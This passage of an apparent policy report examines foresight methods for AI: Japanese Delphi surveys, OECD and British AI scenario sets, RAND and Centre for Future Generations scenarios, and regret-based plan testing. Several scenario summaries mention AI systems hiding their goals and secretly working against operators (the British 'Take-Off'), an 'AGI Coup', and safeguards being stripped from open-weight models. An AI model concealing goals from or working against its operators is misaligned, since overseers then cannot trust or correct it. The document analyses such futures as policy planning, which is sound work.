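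| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came fully true fell with every survey, but the committees were also choosing harder topics, so the decline does not show that Japanese experts were getting worse at foresight. Respondents expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to come true fairly soon, compared with fewer than 2% in the fifth. The committees also wrote more topics about technologies coming into widespread use, and graders find it hard to say when that has happened.

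The panels graded generously. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, all of them only in part. One was that human efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget. The panels judged at the end of 2009 that this had partly happened, though the planet was still warming.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) assessed topics from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, along with 147 topics that earlier graders had marked as unrealised. Again, about 70% of the 1,596 topics had come true wholly or partly. The institute's researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then put the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and asked people with foresight experience to settle the rest. The search for documents makes this check more objective than a panel's opinion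 alone, but "partly" still included vaguely worded topics that had come about to some degree.

Even a strict 70% would be weak evidence about the Delphi method itself. The committees wrote the topics before any respondent saw them, so the figure mainly measures how well committees choose plausible technologies. Testing the Delphi answers would require comparing the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo says NISTEP did not do this because it is often hard to identify the year something was achieved.

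Topics that respondents expected early came true more often than those they expected late, so the forecast dates were somewhat informative. But respondents misjudged the timing of whole fields. Of 46 life-science topics that the 1992 panel expected after 2010, 29 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009, whereas only one or two topics in energy or space were ahead of schedule. In a survey just before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015.

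They could be just as wrong by being too optimistic. In 1977, the panel expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading. The expected date moved to 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey, depending on which field's experts answered, and to 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. Each later panel could see that the previous one had been too optimistic, but still placed success about 15 to 20 years ahead.

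### How the surveys handled AI

Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched all 12 surveys for topics that mention AI and found 122.

| Survey | AI topics |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa match these numbers to waves of enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010. A Delphi panel can only date the developments on its questionnaire, and the committees' interest in AI was lowest just before the technology took off. The only AI topic in 2005 was a chip that could understand emotions, and there were none in 2010. Two years later, a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest convinced many researchers that the approach worked. A keyword search misses topics that describe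 AI under another name, so the true gap may be smaller.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa counted the AI topics without grading them, so their figures give no success rate. The few grades that Yokoo reports show that a topic's grade depends heavily on its wording and on when it is graded. The 1992 panel expected AI that imitates the brain's thought process by 2017. Graders considered this partly achieved by the end of 2009, long before AI could hold a general conversation, and a stricter panel might have disagreed. Yokoo also lists voice-input programming, which the 1977 panel expected by 1996, as a failure for lack of demand. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI model and have it write the code, so a new panel would probably reverse that verdict.

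The committees did better in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when they included a topic on AI that understands what people are saying and joins in the conversation. In 2019, they included a society in which AI is widespread and 30% of working-age people do not work, the kind of topic our labour ministry would want. Respondents scored its importance at 62. In the latest survey, a topic in which AI creates jobs and halves working hours scored 86. None of the five topics rated most important in that survey was specifically about AI. They were recycling in battery production, urban flooding, levee failures, protection against hacking, and weather forecasting (Koiwai, 2026).

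### Experts on governing AI

Delphi surveys can also address questions other than when something will happen. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a variant called a Real-Time Delphi in its work on governing the transition to AGI. Participants answer online, see the group's current answers and comments, and can return to revise their own until the survey closes. This counts as a Delphi because people get feedback and a chance to change their minds, but anyone who visits only once has in effect answered an ordinary survey. Organisers should therefore report how many people came back. A panel's views on how governments ought to regulate AGI also cannot be checked directly against events, as a predicted date can.

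The OECD surveyed its Expert Group on AI Futures about 131 possible developments and policies: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members first commented on a draft list. From August 2023, they rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and again for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. OECD staff also calculated how much the ratings varied, to identify subjects worth debating.

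This was a single-round survey followed by a discussion. Members saw early results at meetings in September 2023, and some suggested repeating the survey later to see whether opinions had changed. The OECD's staff said only that they would consider it. Without a second rating, nobody can tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

The importance score also combined the size of an effect with its likelihood, much as the conservation scan's single score does. Some members suspected a further bias towards familiar subjects and saw signs of it in the strong ratings for AI safety and the somewhat higher ratings for risks than for benefits.

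The OECD's staff then chose material for scenarios by taking the fifth of the items rated most important and keeping those in the top half for actionability. The resulting desirable futures included controlled training and release of high-risk models, and the undesirable ones included an international race to the bottom on safety. The filter makes sense for choosing policies but less so for choosing scenarios, because it removes serious risks that governments do not yet know how to reduce. Members had warned that low actionability did not mean low priority.

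### Asking AI researchers once

The best-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive come from large surveys in which researchers answer once and never see one another's reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both come from the most recent large survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues. A journal published the survey in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, so the figures predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

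Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from whether the question made respondents think of tasks or of whole jobs. The gap is hard to explain as a considered view, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, arguing that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as engineers to build it. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption in both questions.

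Sarma and colleagues report that even smaller changes in how a question frames the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen within 20 years. A person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but many respondents seem to form their estimates only when they read the question.

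The same survey's median dates had also moved earlier since the 2022 round, by 13 years for AI outperforming people at every task and by 48 years for full automation. Because the wording was comparable, the shift is better evidence that opinion changed than either date is of when the event will happen.

A standing panel can track such changes more reliably than separate surveys because the same people answer each time. Sarma and colleagues note that the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from one such panel, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. Repeated polling is a Delphi only if the panellists see one another's answers.

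A Delphi survey would not necessarily solve the wording problem, because experts can agree on a date while thinking of different events. Exchanging reasons helps if it reveals the misunderstanding. In its 2014 questionnaire, NISTEP asked for two dates: when a technology would first work somewhere in the world, and when people in Japan would be using it. The most common gap between the two dates in the first round was about five years. A labour ministry would need both dates from its own panel, because claims handlers will need retraining or benefits when insurers start using the software, which may be years after a laboratory shows that it works.

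## Building a set of AI scenarios

Suppose a Delphi panel has given the labour ministry a date by which insurers will settle routine claims without human help. The ministry still doesn't know what will happen to the claims handlers, because that depends on how many other firms are automating at the same time and whether new jobs are appearing elsewhere. Scenario writers combine uncertainties like these into a few contrasting futures. Because they could write hundreds, much of the method is deciding which to keep.

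### Two axes, four futures

The simplest method uses two uncertainties. Planners list the factors that could shape the future they care about and choose two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. They give each a pair of opposite outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations. Wack's scenarios about gas supply and oil regulation at Shell's French company had this form, and so do the World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs.

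The ministry might choose AI's capability and firms' adoption of it as the two axes of its grid. A group of officials could fill in the grid in a day, and everyone would remember the four results. But two of the scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 would fall in the same quarter, because in both AI can do most of what a remote worker does and firms use it widely. Unemployment stays stable in one and rises to recession levels in the other. Whoever wrote the story for that quarter would have to choose one of these outcomes, and the ministry would never see the other.

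The grid also works badly if the axes depend on each other. If firms adopt AI mainly because it has become more capable, a future with weak AI and heavy adoption is hard to believe, so the planners have only three plausible futures.

Morphological analysis lets planners vary more than two uncertainties at once. They list every combination of outcomes and remove the ones whose parts don't fit together. The Centre for Future Generations chose the method for this reason when building its AI scenarios, and cited its use in Norway's security planning.

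### From 32 futures to five

British officials wrote their first AI scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, using workshops and morphological analysis. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI will improve itself and how far countries will rely on global supply chains. They grouped these into five: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and cooperation between countries. They also treated some developments as fairly certain, much as Wack had separated out predetermined events, and assumed them in all five published scenarios. For example, they expected the best models to keep improving for the next few years and a few companies to stay at or near the front.

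Next, the Government Office for Science gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the outcomes were gradual improvement in systems that only respond to requests, or an early AGI that acts without human input and sets its own goals. The office admits that this was "unrealistically binary", but having two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties kept the number of possible futures to a manageable 32 (2⁵).

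The team checked whether each outcome could plausibly occur alongside each outcome on the other axes. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair of axes has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 combinations to check.

If the experts decide that weak AI and heavy use cannot occur together, they remove 2³ = 8 of the 32 futures, because the other three axes can still take either value. That leaves 24. If they also decide that open access rules out reliable safety, another eight futures have that combination, but two of those were already removed because they also combine weak AI with heavy use, so 32 − 8 − 8 + 2 = 18 remain.

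The real checks left 13 futures. As few as four judgments could have produced that number, if each ruled out a pair of outcomes and each pair shared an outcome with the next. Reversing any one of those four would bring back two or three futures. A shortlist can therefore depend heavily on a few opinions about which outcomes are compatible.

The experts then voted to help pick five futures, based on how diverse and informative they were rather than how likely. Officials scored each future from 1 to 5 on every axis, which restored some of the detail lost by using binary outcomes, and wrote a narrative of how the world might get there by 2030.

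Voting for a varied set of scenarios can still leave gaps. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation, so departments using them never had to consider what they would do if countries cooperated closely on AI.

Grouping 27 uncertainties into five caused another problem. At the "higher use" end of its axis, the office combined widespread AI with companies that tell people when they are using it and a public that feels positive about it. It's easy to imagine AI being widespread and widely resented, but that combination didn't fit at either end. The writers had to bring resentment back in the narratives, one of which features a strong public backlash.

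### The 2026 edition

When the Government Office for Science rewrote its scenarios in 2026, it responded to reviewers by giving labour displacement its own axis, to separate how widely firms use AI from how AI affects jobs. Six axes scored from 1 to 5 allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, with 375 pairs of scores to check. The office seems to have started from its old scenarios instead of screening all of these. An annex traces four of the new scenarios to versions from 2023, and only Augmented Growth, which the office added to balance risks with opportunities, has entirely new themes.

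The scores run from 1, the lowest outcome the office considers plausible for 2030, to 5, the highest. A 1 for capability therefore still means AI much better than that of 2026, and a 5 for security (previously called safety) still allows some malicious use. A 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation | Britain in 2030 |
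|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI progress has slowed since 2028 and adds little to growth. Firms cut junior roles or hire fewer people. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Cheap open models help both businesses and criminals. The most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some managers. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | People stay involved in most tasks. The economy booms and unemployment is stable. |
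| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Firms replace large numbers of office workers, and growth weakens. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system hides its goals. Growth is rapid, with unemployment above recession levels. |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for instance, has a 3 for distribution in the main text and a 2 in the annex.

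The labour ministry would probably turn first to Transformation Economy. In this scenario, AI systems match the average person at most cognitive tasks from 2029 and can do most remote work. They complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, and rarely make mistakes. Most users rely on two American companies, because nobody else can afford to train the leading systems. Some rivals have collapsed and others have retreated into niches. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 18 months behind.

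The systems generally do what their operators want, though criminals still get considerable help from open models. Firms rush to adopt AI despite the legal risks, partly because start-ups built around AI are disrupting slower competitors. Software companies and brokers that make their money as intermediaries go out of business.

Most firms automate many of their remote jobs. Only half of the people they replace find new work, many for lower pay. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, although employers still want experienced experts. People whose work is physical or face to face are safer, but robots are starting to displace factory workers too. The managers who remain oversee teams of AI agents and overrule them less and less.

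Unemployment rises to recession levels. People who have lost income spend less, and much of the profit from AI goes abroad, so Britain's economy gains little from a huge rise in productivity. The government collects less income tax and pays more in benefits. AI is the decisive political issue, with large protests and populist parties campaigning against it. Britain depends on American technology and has little leverage in trade negotiations. In the years to 2040, displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. This may stabilise unemployment, but it risks leaving a small, wealthy elite and a majority in insecure work.

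This ending depends on the narrative as well as the six scores. Take-Off has even more labour displacement, yet its economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom because asset owners spend heavily and firms invest. More capable AI explains some of the difference. But whether mass layoffs would drag the economy down is one of the most important questions for a finance ministry, and the office chose an answer when it wrote the narratives. An official who compared only the scores would not notice this choice.

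### What the British scenarios leave out

The scenarios leave out UK policy because if Transformation Economy, for example, included a national retraining scheme, the labour ministry could not see how the country would fare without one. But the omission also means that problems build up with no government trying to solve them. The Government Office for Science conceded in its first edition that it was implausible for ministers to do nothing until 2030. That edition also had no largely benign scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. In a small public-opinion study based on the scenarios, participants found AI's risks easier to picture than its opportunities, perhaps partly because of what they had read.

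British policy is hard to keep out of the scenarios completely. In Augmented Growth, patients benefit from AI in transformed public services, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards with the EU. Both would require decisions by the British government. A health department that tested a plan for AI in hospitals against this scenario would be assuming that something like the plan had already worked.

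The Government Office for Science also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. Its scenarios overlap, and it expects the real future to combine parts of several, so five probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense. The chance that 2030 will fully match any one narrative is close to zero. The office could still have given odds for its three levels of capability, which are mutually exclusive.

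Of the limitations the office acknowledges, the one about adoption matters most to a labour ministry. The office generally assumed that firms would use AI more as the technology became more capable, though it accepts that laws, culture or restricted access might hold them back. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The set therefore has no future in which AI could do most office work but employers are slow to use it. In that future, a ministry might have far more time to retrain workers than in any of the published scenarios.

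The office also warns that shortages of electricity and computing power could limit AI more than its scenarios suggest, and that public trust could be one of the strongest influences on adoption. Departments interested in job quality, inequality or loneliness may have to develop those subjects themselves.

### Varying only the pace of progress

The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 differ mainly in how fast AI's capabilities improve. Hobbs and colleagues call them Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. OECD staff interviewed nine specialists, most of them computer science professors, and revised the scenarios after the organisation's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed them.

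The scenarios describe capability with nine indicators, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the scores are the same in 2030. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, seven indicators reach 5, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

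To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended trends in AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For software engineering, the horizon was about two hours in 2025 and had been doubling every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
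| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubling continues at the same rate | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

At a constant rate, the horizon doubles a little over eight times by mid-2030. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the intervals grow from seven months to nine, twelve and fifteen, and fewer than five doublings fit into the same period. This change reduces the projected horizon from 24 days to two. The last rule, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, cannot hold for long. The intervals would add up to at most 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in about 2031.

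The main scenarios keep the balance between capabilities roughly fixed, so AI that is weak at physical tasks today stays relatively weak at them. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become much more capable but still struggle to learn anything lasting after training. The OECD considers how public acceptance and investment could speed up or slow progress, but its scenarios describe what AI can do, and it leaves governments to work out the effects on jobs.

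The OECD's range starts lower than the British one. Its first scenario is a plateau at about the level of 2025, whereas even in Slow Burn AI becomes much better than it was in 2026. The two may not disagree, because Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, while the British office could consider several more months of progress, including a software horizon that had reached 12 hours by February 2026. The OECD's interviewees expected AI progress by 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

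### Nine yes-or-no questions

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They removed those that mainly cause or result from others, and turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models.

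The staff left job losses out of the final nine because they thought job losses depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British office instead gave labour displacement its own axis. The British choice looks better for a labour ministry, since Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what a given level of AI would do.

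Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre's staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four exclusions they describe would leave 210 combinations. They then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups of similar futures. Most of the reduction therefore came from judgments about which futures resembled one another and which policymakers needed to see.

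One of the staff's exclusions rules out a Chinese developer with a year's lead, which they may not have intended. Unless there is an international agreement, they exclude any world where one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer with a year's lead would satisfy both.

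After the experts' comments and several rewrites, the Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with two endings each. They are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. To help readers navigate them, the Centre sorts them by only two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

Governments respond in these scenarios. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, hackers exploit the resulting uncensored versions, and the US, the EU and China pass laws against publishing the largest models. Readers can see how decisions might lead to different futures, but an EU official would find it harder to test a new policy in a world where the EU has already acted. The Centre also deliberately left out most effects on particular industries and everyday life.

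The published graphs show, for instance, how much computing power the largest training run might use each year. This amount initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold a year in Takeoff. The staff chose these rates to fit the stories, so the graphs illustrate their assumptions and are not independent evidence for them.

### Starting from the outcome

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios for RAND about the balance of power between the United States and its rivals. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can, and assume AGI is possible and will be transformative. They chose scenarios for their potential impact, even when they seemed unlikely.

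| Result | Several developers race | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The axes came from published work and from 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, who often said that the number of developers would matter. The interviewees resisted reducing the outcomes to the US winning or losing, so there are four outcomes instead of two. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth, in which the US and its rivals all gain power over everyone else, but merged it into the first two. A country like Britain would probably have wanted it kept separate, since it would be among those losing power.

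Each scenario comes with the assumptions it depends on, so a reader who doubts one can see which part of the scenario fails. In the first, the US and its allies get ahead because they continue to attract talent, cooperate to keep advanced chips from their rivals, and succeed in controlling AGI. Pavel and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, since a country that follows quickly might gain almost as much.

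Planners normally vary causes and then work out the results, but one of RAND's two axes is a result. This guarantees that American readers will consider outcomes they would rather not think about, but the grid cannot show which causes lead to which outcomes. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a "crucial determinant" of the outcome, yet every outcome appears in both columns, so only the stories can support that claim. They also acknowledge that the axes influence each other. For example, cheaper training could increase the number of developers and make it harder for the US to dominate.

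### Whose assumptions?

A handful of scenarios picked from hundreds of possibilities may mostly reflect what the people who chose them already believed. Readers may then assume that a future missing from the set is implausible.

The treatment of open models supports the objection. In the British set of 2023, the two scenarios with the widest access to AI scored 1 and 2 for safety. In 2026, the Open Frontier scenario scored 5 for distribution and 2 for security. The Centre for Future Generations dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, and says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A minister deciding whether to restrict open models could read both sets without finding a future in which such models are powerful, widespread and fairly safe. The British office warns that people can easily remove the safeguards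 from open models, but it also says that openness allows more thorough evaluation.

The 2026 British set treats very capable AI similarly. AI surpasses human experts at virtually everything only in Take-Off, where it secretly works against its operators. Take-Off developed from a 2023 scenario that scored 4 for safety. The office merged that scenario with a less safe one and lowered the score to 1, so departments no longer have a scenario in which AI this capable behaves as intended.

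Scenario teams usually reply that they consulted many experts, and this does sometimes change a set. The Centre's staff had assumed that an arms race between the US and China would end in acute conflict. Their reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, and the published scenario has both endings. But the four organisations draw on some of the same people. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD's scenarios, also contributed to the Centre's, and the British office thanks Hobbs as an outside expert in its 2026 edition. Agreement between the sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Pavel and colleagues accept that their interviewees' blind spots may have carried over into the RAND scenarios.

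A better reply is that these methods leave a record. Because the Centre published its definitions and some of its exclusions, readers can see that it excluded a Chinese lead. People who write a single vivid story about the future rarely list the futures they rejected. Publishing every excluded pair, with the reason for excluding it, would take little work and make this reply much stronger.

Users can also adapt an existing set, though this may narrow it further. The Government Office for Science describes how Britain's health department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated highly capable AI as given. That suited a department interested in how to deploy advanced AI, but it never tested its plans against a future in which AI disappoints. The labour ministry could instead combine scenarios from several sets, taking a halt in progress from the OECD, Chinese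 dominance from RAND and mass layoffs from the British set, then write the missing scenario about slow employers itself.

The objection is right about where the scenarios come from, but they are still useful, because a scenario can reveal a weakness in a plan without being typical of what might happen. The number of scenarios that share an outcome, however, doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Three of the five British scenarios score 3 or more for labour displacement, and the ministry can't infer the probability of large job losses from that. The British office warns readers not to treat its findings as predictions, but it also reports that adoption is rapid and extensive "in most futures", even though it chose those futures itself.

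### Letting AI write the scenarios

The first British edition included an early trial of using AI to write scenarios. The Government Office for Science used AI tools to make some of the report's images and short texts, and labelled them. The quality varied. The tools did poorly at depicting diverse groups of people, and one image that was supposed to show experts signing a letter showed them signing the table. The office meant to illustrate what AI could do in 2023, so the results don't show how well a current model would write scenarios.

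Scenario sets stay small partly because narratives take effort to write and partly because readers have limited time. A current model could draft narratives for all 13 of the shortlisted British futures in minutes, but people would still need time to read them. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten scenarios because it did not want to overwhelm its readers.

AI might be more useful for checking which outcomes can occur together. The labour ministry could ask several models and several independent groups of experts to judge the same 40 pairs. Officials could concentrate on the pairs where the answers differed. They should be less reassured when the models all agree, because models trained on published AI scenarios may share assumptions, including the idea that open AI must be unsafe.

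## Testing plans against scenarios and watching for triggers

Officials gain little from scenarios until they test their plans against them. Suppose a labour ministry has drafted a scheme to pay for a year of retraining for anyone who loses an office job to AI. The simplest test is to list the scheme's assumptions and check whether each one holds in each scenario.

The scheme is based on the assumptions that people who need help have lost a job, that other jobs will be available when they finish the course, and that the government can afford it. Each assumption fails in at least one of the British scenarios. In Slow Burn, some firms hire fewer people, so many of the young people affected have no job to lose and would not qualify. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, and the government collects less income tax just as more people apply. The ministry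 could open the scheme to school leavers, which looks sensible whichever scenario is more likely. A large reserve for the worst years is harder to justify, because the money would go unused in Slow Burn.

Convergence Analysis describes a similar exercise at the AI developer Anthropic, which sorted futures by how difficult it will be to make AI safe. Anthropic aimed to develop better safety techniques and better ways to measure how safe a system is. The measurements would be useful whether the problem turns out to be easy or insoluble. If it is easy, they will confirm that the techniques work. If it is insoluble, the techniques will fail, but the measurements could convince other people of the danger. However, Anthropic was assessing its own plan, and people who do that may not look very hard for a scenario in which it would fail.

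Testing a plan against every possible future soon becomes unmanageable. In work that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield asked how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their four variables with three possible values each and one with six allow 3⁴ × 6 = 486 futures, so they examined each variable separately. That can give the wrong answer when variables interact. The labour ministry might cope with sudden layoffs if other employers were hiring, and with a weak job market if layoffs came slowly, but not with sudden layoffs in a weak job market.

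### Running one plan through many futures

Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems with too many possible futures to discuss one by one. Analysts start with a plan and use a computer to search for the conditions in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and finding the best plan for it. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for drought.

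Planners first list the plans they could adopt, the uncertainties they cannot control, the models that predict each plan's result in a given future, and the measures of success. They then test each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again.

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. The ministry wants an emergency payment system that can handle 200,000 claims when layoffs begin and 50,000 more with each month that passes. It is unsure how many claims there will be at the peak (100,000 to 1 million, in steps of 100,000) and how many months the peak will take to arrive (1 to 12). That makes 120 futures. The model is a single line:

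capacity at the peak = 200,000 + 50,000 × months until the peak

The plan succeeds if capacity at least equals the number of claims. It fails in 60 of the 120 futures.

The analysts now look for a short description of those failures, a step known as scenario discovery. "At least 500,000 claims within eight months" fits 48 futures, and the plan fails in 44 of them. The description therefore has a precision of 92% (44 of 48) and a recall of 73% (44 of the 60 failures), the same measures researchers use to evaluate horizon scans. The description is also a scenario, but the analysts reached it by finding where the plan is weak, whereas the British office's experts voted for their scenarios before anyone had a plan to test.

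The ministry can then compare two ways to fix the plan. If it doubles the starting capacity to 400,000, the plan fails in 36 futures. If it instead doubles the monthly expansion to 100,000, the plan fails in 28. But among the futures where the peak arrives within three months, the plan fails in 16 with the larger starting capacity and 18 with the faster expansion. A ministry that worries mainly about sudden layoffs should therefore pay for capacity in advance.

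The officials chose which futures to include, so a failure in 60 futures out of 120 does not mean a 50% chance of failure. If they had stopped at 500,000 claims, the original plan would have failed in only 9 of 60. The counts also depend on the model's assumption that the ministry can hire and train staff at a steady rate during a crisis. If it can't, every failure count above is too low.

The choice of measure can also hide a plan's failure, as Convergence Analysis points out about plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. A plan that held the risk at 1% a year might satisfy a minister who judges it annually, but the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

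RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting adopts the aim of this method but relies on written argument instead of a model. Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that "perform reasonably well across multiple plausible futures", such as hiring technical experts into government and building the capacity to test AI systems. A model would be harder to trust for AI than for water, because hydrologists can check theirs against decades of river records, and nobody has records of an economy in which AI does most office work. Even so, officials who built a rough model would have to state how quickly they thought layoffs could come, which they can leave vague in a written scenario.

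### Choosing by regret

Testing shows where each plan fails, but the ministry still has to pick one. Suppose it can wait, build its payment system in stages, or build it all at once, and it scores each plan in three futures. The scores here are invented for illustration, and a higher score means a better result after costs.

| Plan | AI slows | AI continues | AI takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 4 | 0 |
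| Build in stages | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Build at once | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

regret = best payoff available in that future − the plan's payoff in that future

If AI takes off, the best available payoff is 8 and waiting yields 0, so waiting has a regret of 8. The full set of regrets is below.

| Plan | AI slows | AI continues | AI takes off | Largest regret |
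|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Build in stages | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Build at once | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A ministry that wants to minimize its largest regret will build in stages, and it can make that decision without estimating probabilities.

Now suppose the ministry's advisers give AI an 80% chance of slowing, a 15% chance of continuing and a 5% chance of taking off. Waiting has an expected value of 0.80 × 8 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.0. Building in stages comes to 6.75 and building at once to 3.7. A ministry that wants the best result on average should wait, even though waiting has the largest regret in the table.

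The two answers differ because one rule uses only each plan's worst case and the other weights every case by its probability. The use of regret doesn't cause the difference, because if the ministry averaged the regrets using the same probabilities, waiting would again be better by 0.25 points.

If the chance that AI continues stays at 15%, building in stages has the higher expected value once the chance of take-off passes about 9%. Two advisers who put that chance at 5% and 10% would probably think they broadly agree, yet they should recommend different plans.

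Choosing by largest regret has its own flaw, because adding an option nobody wants can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes an immediate guaranteed income for every adult, with payoffs of 0, 2 and 12. The ministry rejects it because its largest regret is 8. But the proposal raises the best payoff available in a take-off from 8 to 12, which raises the largest regret from building in stages to 7. Building at once still has a largest regret of 5, so it now ranks first. An official who wanted to build everything at once could get that result by adding an extravagant option to the list.

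The payoffs are also open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual argument for preparing early, which is that being unprepared for transformative AI could be disastrous, whereas preparing too soon only costs some money. They reply that acting too soon also does real harm, which is harder to see because nobody can count the innovations that a premature rule prevented. They add that officials could use the argument to justify almost any precaution. Someone who agreed with them might score building at once below 3 if AI slows.

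### Whether to attach probabilities

Sarma and colleagues have some sympathy with the British office's decision to leave probabilities out of its scenarios. They want planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust evidence about the direction of AI, but give little weight to specific dates. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, because it hasn't arrived. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions that found no clear difference between those of experts and non-experts.

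Their caution about dates is reasonable, but the defence analogy leaves out the hard part, which is that defence ministries also have to divide a limited budget between Taiwan and everything else. A labour ministry that states no odds and then waits is acting as though the chance of take-off were below about 9%. It would be better to write the number down so that others can dispute it.

In a 2020 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. For each scenario, planners write short-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world is heading towards it. Forecasters then assign probabilities to the possible answers, and these forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known.

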